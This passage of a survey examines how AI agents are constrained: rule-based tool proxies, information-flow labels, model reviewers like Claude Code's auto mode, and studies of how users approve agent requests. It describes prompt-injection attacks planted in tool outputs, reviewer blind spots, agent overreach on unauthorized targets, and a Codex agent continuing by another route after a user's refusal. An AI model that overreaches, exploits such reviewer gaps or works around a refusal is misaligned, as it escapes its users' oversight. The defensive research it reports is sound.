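*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) points out that a proxy works from the file path the agent wrote, whereas a sandbox works from the file that path leads to. A sandbox such as AgentBound's container also covers whatever a script does, but its limits are coarse. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) says that sandboxes can restrict access to files and the network but struggle with a rule such as "data from customer A should never be sent to customer B". Similarly, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes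 that a sandbox that permits email does not control what the messages contain.

A limited credential still restricts the agent if every check on the user's own computer fails. Parkinson and colleagues note that GitHub already issues tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. However, a tool may hold other credentials, which a limit on one token does not affect.

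### Progent: rules for each call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool proxy that decides by rule. One of its sample rules, in simplified form, is:

allow send_slack_msg when to = alice

When the agent calls a tool, Progent checks the rules for that tool, starting with those that forbid calls, and applies the first one that matches, as Claude Code does. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call. By default, it then returns an explanation to the agent, which can try something else.

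A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes to them as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email contains a request to post a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the model proposes adding three tools. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes the rule above, which allows messages only to that recipient. Conseca writes its policy before the agent reads any email, so it could not adapt in this way.

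The model that proposes these changes may have read text planted by an attacker, so Progent compares the old and new policies with a solver, a program that settles questions of logic exactly. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. In the receipt example, Progent could narrow access from the whole receipts folder to June's without asking, but the agent would need approval to search the inbox for the missing hotel bill. In the researchers' tests, only 6% of changes were expansions.

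AgentDojo is a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated workplace, travel, banking and Slack accounts, in which attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. Progent cut the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. Completion of ordinary AgentDojo tasks fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%, according to Singh and Srinivasa, and completion under attack rose from 54.0% to 61.3%.

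In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore measure how well a model wrote and revised the rules, and are weak evidence of how much protection the approval step adds. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. That reviewer was alert to security, so an ordinary user might do worse.

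### When every call is allowed but the sequence is not

Suppose the user asks the agent to total June's receipts and email the total to their manager. Two rules seem sufficient:

allow read_file when the path is inside receipts/June  
allow send_email when to = the manager's address

The agent reads a hotel bill and a pharmacy receipt, both in June's folder, and emails the total. To be helpful, it also lists the items, including the name of the drug. Each call satisfies its rule, but together they reveal an illness to the user's employer. Forbidding either call would make the task impossible. A Progent rule can search the text of an email for a forbidden word, but whoever writes the rule would have to know the drug's name in advance.

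Singh and Srinivasa tested a similar sequence with a coding agent that could read a file containing a secret and upload reports to one approved service. The project contained planted instructions to upload the secret as well. A sandbox without network access prevented all observed harm, but the agent then completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set of tasks and 12 of 24 in another. Every failed run involved an upload. When a program outside the sandbox sent approved uploads on the agent's behalf, the legitimate uploads worked again, but secrets also reached the approved service. Singh and Srinivasa therefore distinguish approving a destination from approving the data sent to it.

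A rule that specified exactly what an upload could contain stopped both attacks but also rejected two harmless reports because of their formatting. A version that allowed for differences in formatting accepted the harmless reports and still stopped the attacks. These two experiments had only 12 and 4 runs, with a single small model, so they illustrate the tradeoff but do not measure it.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

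Information-flow control labels data and tracks the labels through a program. TaintDroid did this on phones to record leaks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses such labels to block an agent's calls before they run.

A FIDES label can list the people allowed to read the data. Anything derived from two sources may be read only by people on both lists:

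- hotel bill: {user, manager}
- pharmacy receipt: {user}
- text based on both: {user, manager} ∩ {user} = {user}

Under the confidentiality rule, an agent may send data only if every recipient is on that data's list. The manager is not on the list for the combined text, so FIDES blocks the email that names the drug.

But it would also block the email the user asked for, which contains only the total, because the total depends partly on the pharmacy receipt. Someone would have to approve that email. A FIDES policy can make exceptions for values that carry very little information, such as a yes or no, but the researchers did not use this option in their main tests.

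Labels also record whether data comes from a trusted source. If the planning model reads a stranger's email, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and FIDES blocks consequential actions such as bank transfers. To keep those actions available, FIDES stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool, or have a second model with no tools summarize its contents. If the planning model opens the variable itself, it loses access to the restricted actions.

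Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, used a more lenient policy for sending data. It allows a message if every recipient may read the contents *or* if the decision to send was based only on trusted information. This would let the manager receive the total, but it could also let through the list with the drug's name, since the user did ask for an email to the manager. The policy guards against attackers who want to steal data, but an agent can still share too much by mistake without violating it.

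FIDES also does not cover what an observer might infer from the order or choice of an agent's calls. Costa and colleagues argue that closing this gap would block too much legitimate work. TaintDroid leaves a similar gap by design.

### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates planning from reading more strictly. One model receives the user's request and writes a program of tool calls. A second model reads untrusted text and returns values but cannot call tools (Garby, Gordon and Sands, *The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026). CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks this record against a separate policy for each tool, according to *SPA* (2026).

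For the receipts, the planning model would write a program that reads June's folder, adds up the amounts and emails the result. An instruction hidden in a receipt could not add a step to that program, but the program also could not adapt if a receipt were missing. Kolluri and colleagues identify this as the main difference from FIDES, whose planning model can choose to open a variable and accept the restrictions that follow.

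CaMeL also needs better documentation than most tools have. Its planning model writes code to process a tool's output before any output exists, so it needs the format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) had to add output formats to every tool description in two benchmarks. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job, and MCP already lets publishers declare the format.

### Security and task completion together

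An agent that does nothing is perfectly secure, so a security result means little without the share of tasks the agent still completes. The table gives both measures for four systems. *APPA* (2026) combines flow labels with ways for the agent to recover after a refusal. The CaMeL figures come from *SecureClaw* (2026), which ran an adapted version of the published CaMeL code on all of AgentDojo.

| System | Successful attacks, without → with the defense | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with |
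|---|---|---|
| Progent | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| FIDES | 152 → 0 | 84.3% → 50.0% |
| APPA | 30.0–39.5% → 0 of 720 | 90.0–92.5% → 64.2–76.7% |
| CaMeL, rerun | – → 0 of 629 | – → 29.9% |

The APPA row comes from a different benchmark, AgentThreatBench, and its task figures may include runs under attack. The completion rates for FIDES are averages over AgentDojo's four settings with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. AgentDojo's scoring counted three attacks on FIDES as successful, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and found that none had succeeded.

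Some of the lost tasks are unavoidable under these policies. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which a rule against acting on untrusted text forbids. Other losses came from the model's difficulty with variables. With the stronger model o1, completion of travel tasks under FIDES rose from 41% to 68%.

CaMeL's results vary widely. Its developers reported that it solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, but in the rerun it completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (29.9%). The choice of policies may explain part of the gap, since Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its completion of banking tasks. Progent completed 59 of the 97 tasks in the rerun, but at least 20 attacks succeeded against it.

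Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to strict systems. In practice, an agent without these checks has to ask its user to approve each consequential action, so it should not get credit for tasks it could finish only with approval. They counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents running o3-mini could complete without any approvals. An ordinary agent completed 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and their own system, Prudentia, 59.1%.

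Prudentia builds on FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and rules, so it can look for a plan that complies. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document once. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email instead of each action. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals across the benchmark, while FIDES needed 36.8, with similar completion rates. Fewer prompts should reduce habituation, though the researchers assumed that users would answer correctly and did not test this.

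### Elastic least privilege: authority at a price

Prudentia's planner knows the rules, but unused authority costs it nothing. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed "elastic least privilege", which charges an agent for the extra authority it holds. The agent starts with a small baseline that costs nothing. It can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner, on leases that expire automatically, and pays from a budget that refills over time. The charge per minute is

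s × Σ (h × w), summed over the borrowed permissions

Here w is the power of a permission, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent keeps making requests. The factor s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. It is 1.5 when one of the three is present and 3 when two are. The system always refuses a request that would add the third.

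In the paper's example, a coding agent has to repair a public project. It has already been exposed to untrusted input, because anyone can post in the project's list of issues. The charge for borrowing read access to the code is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Adding write access opens a channel to the outside, so the charge for both is 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute. If the agent reads for six minutes, adds write access for another six and then returns both, the total is 93 units, including a surcharge for the second request. If it borrowed both for 20 minutes at the start, the total would be 240.

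Nobody has tested this scheme on an agent. The example comes from a short simulation with parameters chosen to illustrate the idea. The closest evidence is the October rerun of ToolPrivBench, in which adding only notes about each tool's cost helped Qwen3.5-397B slightly. Those notes weren't tied to a budget, so agents might respond more strongly if each tool's cost were deducted from one.

The scheme would still limit an agent that ignored the prices, because a separate program issues the credentials, ends the leases and enforces the forbidden combinations. This works only if every route to a resource passes through that program. The budget limits how much authority an agent holds and for how long, but this does not necessarily limit harm. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a disclosure can take seconds, and recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one.

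### What deterministic enforcement can guarantee

If every action passes through the monitor and the rules and labels are correct, an agent cannot leave its written scope, whatever the model attempts. Testing a model cannot provide this guarantee, because the next input may differ from all the tested ones. Garby and colleagues gave machine-checked proofs that their system tracks labels correctly through every program it can run, including programs a model writes. Their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

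The guarantee concerns the scope, not the purpose behind it. Enforcing a rule that lets an agent delete old branches of a program's code does not establish whether the user meant the copies on their own computer or those on the shared server. Shi and colleagues state that Progent cannot help when someone persuades an agent to prefer one valid product over another, since buying either is within the scope. Kolluri and colleagues write that flow control can replace human approval as a defense against attacks, but not in general, because a model can still misunderstand its task. A model reviewer can consider an action's purpose, but its judgment comes with no such guarantee.

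Advocates of finer rules can reply that where data goes often reveals the purpose it is used for. If only the user and their insurer may receive anything derived from pharmacy receipts, an agent that builds a profile of the user from those receipts cannot send the profile to an advertiser. Rules can also require data to come from a particular source. Zhou and colleagues built a system in which an agent compiling a bibliography can write only entries fetched from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The system rejects any program that does not follow this rule before the program runs. For that task, the rule nearly specifies the purpose.

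This precision requires someone to write the bibliography rule, label the receipts and decide who may read each one. *SPA* notes that CaMeL's guarantees depend on each tool's policy being correct and complete. Finer labels also stop more of the agent's legitimate actions, such as emailing the total to the manager.

Even perfect labels cannot control what an authorized recipient does next, such as an insurer that sells its customers' receipts.

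## Who should judge the requests that rules leave open, the user or another model?

Suppose the agent totaling June's receipts tries to search the user's inbox for the missing hotel bill, and no rule allows or forbids the search. Many agents ask the user to decide and wait for the answer. Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex can instead ask a model reviewer, a second language model that allows the action, blocks it or passes the question on to the user.

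### How carefully people read an agent's requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure alone does not show that users are careless, because attentive users would also approve nearly all the requested commands if nearly all were harmless. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. The gap suggests that people give plans more thought, but users may also reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently.

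In the same data, 62% of users had at some point either switched off Claude Code's permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off.

Programmers describe themselves more favorably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee thought careful review defeated the point of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

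The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so they probably pay less attention than they reported. About three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which is sensible as long as dangerous requests are recognizable.

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a custom environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's model reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

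| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Combining the testers' refusals with the reviewer's blocks would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so they tended to miss the same commands as the reviewer.

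Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that followed 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. This is much more direct evidence of habituation than the recollections of phone users in the study by Felt and colleagues. Some of the decline could have another cause, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved everything quickly.

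Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had nothing to lose, and a programmer guarding a company's live database would presumably do better. The announcement also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which would show whether the 143 had spotted the danger or just refused commands often. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these weaknesses to explain easily.

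### How auto mode decides

Auto mode does not review everything. As Anthropic first described it, Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without review. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because programmers can inspect and undo those with version control, software that keeps every earlier version of a file. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and most other actions go to the reviewer, which works in two stages:

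1. The model gives a one-word answer, to block or not, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass at this point.
2. If the answer was to block, the model receives the same text again and reasons step by step before making the final decision.

The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls from the session. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes tool results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them.

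Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer other inputs. The reviewer did worse on a test of overreach when the explanations and results were included. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The chosen design gives the reviewer too little information. For example, if the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

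When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that it has been the default on every plan since version 2.1.283.

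### What the reviewer gets wrong

Anthropic tested the original reviewer on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees' agents. The first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of them. With both stages, the rate fell to 0.4%, or about 40 calls. A much smaller test used 52 actions that were real overreach. The first stage missed 6.6% of these and the full reviewer missed 17%, so the second stage reduces interruptions but lets more overreach through.

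The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which were missed. If the 52 were a random sample of overreaching actions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 30%. The sample was not random, though. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test excludes any overreach that nobody noticed.

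In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had approved the action. When one user wrote "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to a program), the reviewer treated this as consent to a force-push, a command that can overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

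Consent is harder to judge than danger because less of the evidence is in the command. Anyone who knows what a force-push does can see the risk, but whether the user wanted one depends on what they meant by a four-word instruction. The reviewer has little more evidence of that than the agent did.

*Ajar* (2026), an independent measurement of agent defenses, found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the user's message contained the instruction for it. Giving the user's words that much weight makes sense if the user understands the instruction, but it offers little protection to someone who pastes in a command from a website.

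In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on vague requests. They wrote 128 prompts for four chores, such as deleting old branches of code and canceling jobs on a computing cluster. For each prompt, they specified which targets the user had authorized and which similar ones the agent had to leave alone. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe because they affected a target the user had not authorized. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, or 81%.

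Part of this came from the exemption for file edits. In the paper's example, auto mode blocks a command to cancel job 4819-x but lets the agent delete the same job from a file that lists the jobs. The agent used whichever tool worked and was not trying to evade the reviewer. The experiment probably exaggerates this gap, since few real clusters would keep their list of live jobs in a programmer's project folder. But the reviewer also allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did receive (70%), and it blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (32%).

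Missing facts probably explain some of these errors. A command to cancel a job looks the same whoever owns the job, and the reviewer does not receive the list of owners. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few such facts. For example, it now receives the state of the user's files before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether an upload's destination is public.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Share the reviewer allowed |
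|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands substituted into testers' prompts | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overreach by agents at Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Actions on unauthorized targets after vague requests, excluding exempt file edits | 91 | 70% |

Ji and colleagues caution that their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorized and forbidden targets side by side. The tests also used different versions of the reviewer. Even so, it is plausible that the reviewer does well when an action is unrelated to the task and badly when the agent does the right kind of thing to the wrong target. The commands in the testers' prompts were of the first, easier kind. Someone who knows which jobs are their own might judge the second kind better than the reviewer does, but Ji and colleagues did not test people on these actions.

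Anthropic's evidence from real use also favors auto mode, though less decisively. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

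In another test, the company Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in material that agents read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks switched off, so the reviewer could have stopped very few attacks. The Codex results are better evidence of a reviewer's value, since attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's model reviewer.

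### When users write the rules themselves

Users could avoid many interruptions by settling questions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared this approach with approving each action and with model review. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant took 18 actions on tasks such as sorting email and arranging a trip to the airport. The user's requests required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

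One group of participants approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model had decided beforehand which actions to allow and which to pass on to the participant. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Who decided | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent per person |
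|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, for each action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model, with doubtful actions passed to the user | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User's own standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than individual approval, with a margin from 8 to 32 points. They also blocked about 15 points less than model review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most required actions went ahead under all three designs.

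The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreaching actions led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of these. Only 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions and no required ones, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" there too. They could not have known what "never" would block when they wrote the rule, and "ask" must have looked like the cautious choice.

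People who had chosen "ask" approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that had to review every action. Yan's data cannot explain the difference. Those who chose "ask" may have felt that their rules already protected them, or they may have been more permissive to begin with.

The results for the model reviewer are the most useful for deciding whether the user or the model should make the final decision. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, along with three required ones, and participants approved the overreaching ones 46% of the time. If the model had blocked every action it doubted, no overreach would have happened, but the assistant would have failed to book the airport ride the user wanted.

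Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan defines overreach by the original request, but a user who reads "Add $12 travel insurance" and agrees has arguably authorized the purchase. Of the 109 people asked, 98 approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. But people in the standing-rules group also approved 24 of the 56 actions that they had said, before the simulation, an assistant should never take.

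The study has other limits. It covered one short imaginary day, with no real money or messages at stake. The four categories were coarse, and finer ones might have produced fewer "ask" rules. More than half of the standing-rules group joined in a later, nonrandom round of recruitment, although the result was similar without them. The experiment also gave each action a fixed category, but in a separate test, a program that sorted real tools into such categories would have let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped.

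People blocked about 60% of overreach when Yan asked them about every action, but Anthropic's testers refused only 14% of the dangerous commands. One hypothesis is that the frequency of overreach explains part of this gap. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, so participants saw something questionable every few prompts and had reason to keep looking. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among what could be dozens of routine ones. Yan's prompts were also few and in plain language, whereas shell commands are hard to read. An experiment that varied only the share of overreaching actions could test the hypothesis. If it is right, people will review worst when agents behave well most of the time.

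### Predicting what the user would say

A model could also try to predict what the user would have decided. Wijesekera and colleagues had built such a predictor for Android, and Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built a similar one for requests to share personal data. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide, for each piece of data, whether the assistant should always share it, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it.

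The predictor gives a language model the user's past decisions as examples and combines its answer with the choices of similar users. It matched participants' decisions 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when it was confident. For someone with no recorded decisions, it was right 66.9% of the time.

These figures measure agreement with users, who often shared data that the task did not need. Participants shared such data 78% of the time when they mistakenly believed it was necessary, and 38% of the time even when they had correctly judged it unnecessary. No participant gave the right answer for every item, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of items. A model that imitated these users perfectly would also share data that the task does not need.

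Salerno and colleagues also argue that repeated approval is poor evidence that someone wants the same answer in future, because their respondents clicked through familiar prompts when they were tired or in a hurry. A predictor's accuracy could therefore be misleading. On the Claude Code figures, a predictor that approved every request would match 97% of users' decisions without protecting anyone.

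Some decisions depend on facts that only the user has. Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, give the example of an email asking an agent to forward the details of a family reunion, where nothing in the message shows whether the sender is a relative. They used Janus, a test system for permission designs that involve the user, to try six designs in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. The user's answers greatly affected privacy and security, help from a model could reduce the effort of answering, and no design was best everywhere. Because the users were simulated, the experiment is stronger evidence that a correct answer from the user is valuable than of how often real people would give one.

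### Transparency, shared mistakes and control

Users can disagree with a reviewer only if they know it exists. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 by using them as a customer would. They found that the products tended either to ask users constantly or to rely on a model that users could neither inspect nor adjust.

The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval. A user who wanted to be asked every time had no setting for that, and the only stricter option was to block the tool. Codex was more open, giving its model reviewer a separate switch that was off by default, but the switch covered all tools at once.

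ChatGPT's behavior differed the most between modes. In ordinary chats, it asked the user to approve every action that had a permission attached. In agent mode, where it controls a browser on OpenAI's computers, Michael and Roesner found no permissions to set, and ChatGPT opened Gmail freely.

These were outside observations of closed products that change often, so the details may be out of date. The objection does not apply in the same way to Claude Code's auto mode, because Anthropic announces it and users can turn it off or add actions that the reviewer must never allow. But within those limits, a model still makes the decisions, and most users will never read its reasons.

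An agent and its reviewer can also make the same mistake. The original reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also the agent's model in the tests by Ji and colleagues. If both misinterpret "my stale job" in the same way, the reviewer will approve the agent's error. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer, which reduces this risk because the reviewer has to reach its own conclusion. Using models from different companies might reduce it further. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) ran auto mode this way, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. None of these tests isolates the effect of sharing a model, so its size is unknown.

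Everyone who uses auto mode also depends on the same reviewer, so its errors coincide across users, and an attacker who finds a command it allows can use that command against all of them. Anthropic hired the safety company Apollo Research to look for such weaknesses, and after fixes the reviewer still missed 7% of Apollo's synthetic attacks. However, human reviewers' decisions do not vary much in practice either if nearly all of them approve nearly everything.

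The loss of control is harder to weigh because people are poor judges of how much control they have. Yan's participants reported feeling about equally in control under all three designs, even though their own rules let through the most overreach. An approval button can therefore reassure users without protecting them, which weakens the case for prompts as a safeguard. Users still have a claim to decide matters of preference, because a reviewer can judge whether buying a lounge pass was part of the task but can't know whether the pass is worth $25 to the traveler.

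### Which decisions to leave with the user

On this evidence, a model should review routine commands. Most users have stopped reading them closely, and even a reviewer that misses 17% of real overreach is a large improvement on a person who refuses only 5% of clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for users who do read carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

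The user's attention is better spent on a few questions that the reviewer answers badly, such as what a vague request covers, whether a stranger is a relative, and whether to do something irreversible. The agent can ask these questions in its plan, since users evidently read plans, but a plan made at the start can't cover a hotel bill that the agent doesn't yet know is missing.

Software can also make some questions unnecessary. In the system that *Shall We Approve?* describes, the software can roll back a command that the reviewer blocks. That works for files on the user's computer, but not for an email that has already been sent.

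Whether the user or a model decides, it must be clear what a refusal rules out. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues turned down several of Codex's requests. Codex then stopped asking and continued by another route, and the programmer could not tell whether that route respected the refusal. In auto mode, too, the agent is supposed to look for another way after a block, which is usually what the user wants. But someone who refuses access to a file of passwords may be objecting to the use of that file or to any use of their passwords, and a "Deny" button doesn't distinguish between the two. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say which they mean.

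## Who should check declared purposes, and what should follow when they are false?

Users and model reviewers judge one action at a time, and they usually have only the publisher's description of what a tool or skill does. Several other parties could check that description before or after an agent relies on it.

### What each checker can find out

| Checker | Evidence it can obtain | Reason to check | Reason to hold back |
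|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Its own code, servers and intentions | Fewer failures and complaints | A false statement may attract users or data |
| Store or registry | Every package it lists, and how similar packages compare | Its reputation | Review costs money and shrinks the catalog |
| Agent vendor | Users' requests and the agent's tool calls | Users blame the vendor for harm | Add-ons make the agent more useful |
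| Employer | Logs of its own agents and accounts | It bears the losses and much of the legal responsibility | Review slows its staff |
| Independent auditor | Public packages, and whatever a client opens to it | Publications or fees | The client may be the company under audit |
| Regulator | Documents and explanations it can legally demand | Its legal duty | It can investigate few cases |

A store that reads the receipt skill's script can find the usage record and the backup upload. But it doesn't know that a user asked only about June, so it can't tell that opening November's folder was unnecessary. The agent's vendor can often tell, because its software handles both the request and the tool calls. Neither can see what the developer does with the usage records after receiving them.

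The vendor's access also creates a conflict of interest. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), several companies had planned to train their models on private messages obtained through agents or similar tools. The regulator told them that this would break the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and they promised not to do it. A vendor that keeps more records to check its agents also holds more data that it may want to use for something else. The case also shows the value of a regulator's access, since testing the software could not have revealed a plan that the companies had not yet carried out.

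Companies have a strong reason to check and can see what their own agents did, but the records carry a legal risk. Justin Webb, a lawyer at Snap, warned that companies have to consider whether an opponent in a lawsuit could obtain their logs of agents' decisions, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Independent researchers produced much of the published evidence on false descriptions, for both phones and agents. They can examine anything the public can download, but they can't make anyone fix the problems they find. When Egele and colleagues reported that Gowalla uploaded address books, Apple referred them to the developer.

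### What Google's checks achieved on Android

A store has more power because it can refuse to list an app. In October 2018, Google (2018) announced limits on the permissions to read text messages and call logs. Google says an app may request these permissions only for certain uses, which the developer must declare in a form. Google may remove apps that lack the form or break the policy. In January 2019, Bankhead (2019) told developers in *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes* that the removals were coming.

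Engadget's *Android saw a 98 percent drop in apps* (2020) reports that, by Google's own count, the number of apps in the store with access to this data fell by 98% in 2019 as a result. Google said the remaining apps needed the data for their core tasks.

The figure measures access rather than misuse, and some of the apps that lost access had used it for honest purposes. XDA Developers' *Google will remove unapproved apps that use call log/SMS permissions* gives the example of Cerberus, which let people find a lost phone that had no Internet connection by sending it a text message. A call recorder used the call log to match recordings with phone numbers. Both apps had to remove these features. Tasker, a phone automation app, won an appeal, and Google added an exemption for such apps.

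Google also tried a gentler method. From August 2017 it notified developers who submitted an app for testing if the app requested a permission that almost no similar apps requested. Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps*, describe how the system worked:

1. A language model turned each app's name, category and description into a position in a mathematical space, along with data on which apps users tended to look at together. Similar apps ended up close to each other. Gmail's nearest neighbor was another email app, and a chess app was about twice as far away.
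2. The system took the 150 to 200 nearest apps as the app's peers.
3. If fewer than 1% of the peers requested a permission, the developer received a notice. Google raised this threshold to 3% in September 2018.

The notice left the decision to the developer but mentioned that unnecessary permissions could affect an app's visibility in the store. By February 2019, the system had sent notices about 19,215 apps. The researchers compared these apps with two groups that received no notices.

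| Apps | Removed at least one permission | Average number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual permission, developer notified | 59% | 2.7 |
| Unusual permission, developer not notified | 45% | 1.7 |
| No unusual permission | 9% | 0.3 |

The best estimate of the notices' effect is therefore 14 percentage points, the difference between 59% and 45%. Even that may be too high, because Google did not assign the groups at random, and developers who submit their apps for testing may be more careful to begin with.

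The 59% also counts the removal of any permission, including ones the notice did not mention. Developers removed only 5,725 of the 28,446 permissions they were warned about, or 20%. Even if each of those removals came from a different app, at least 49% of the 11,289 apps in the 59% dropped only permissions that the notice did not mention. Peddinti and colleagues suggest that a notice about one permission led developers to reconsider the rest. Responses also varied by permission, with 65% of apps dropping access to the phone's list of accounts after a notice about it, compared with 7% for the camera.

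A ban with exceptions works for a small number of sensitive permissions that have few legitimate uses. Notices can cover many more permissions and do little harm when they are wrong, but a dishonest developer can ignore them.

### Stores for tools and skills

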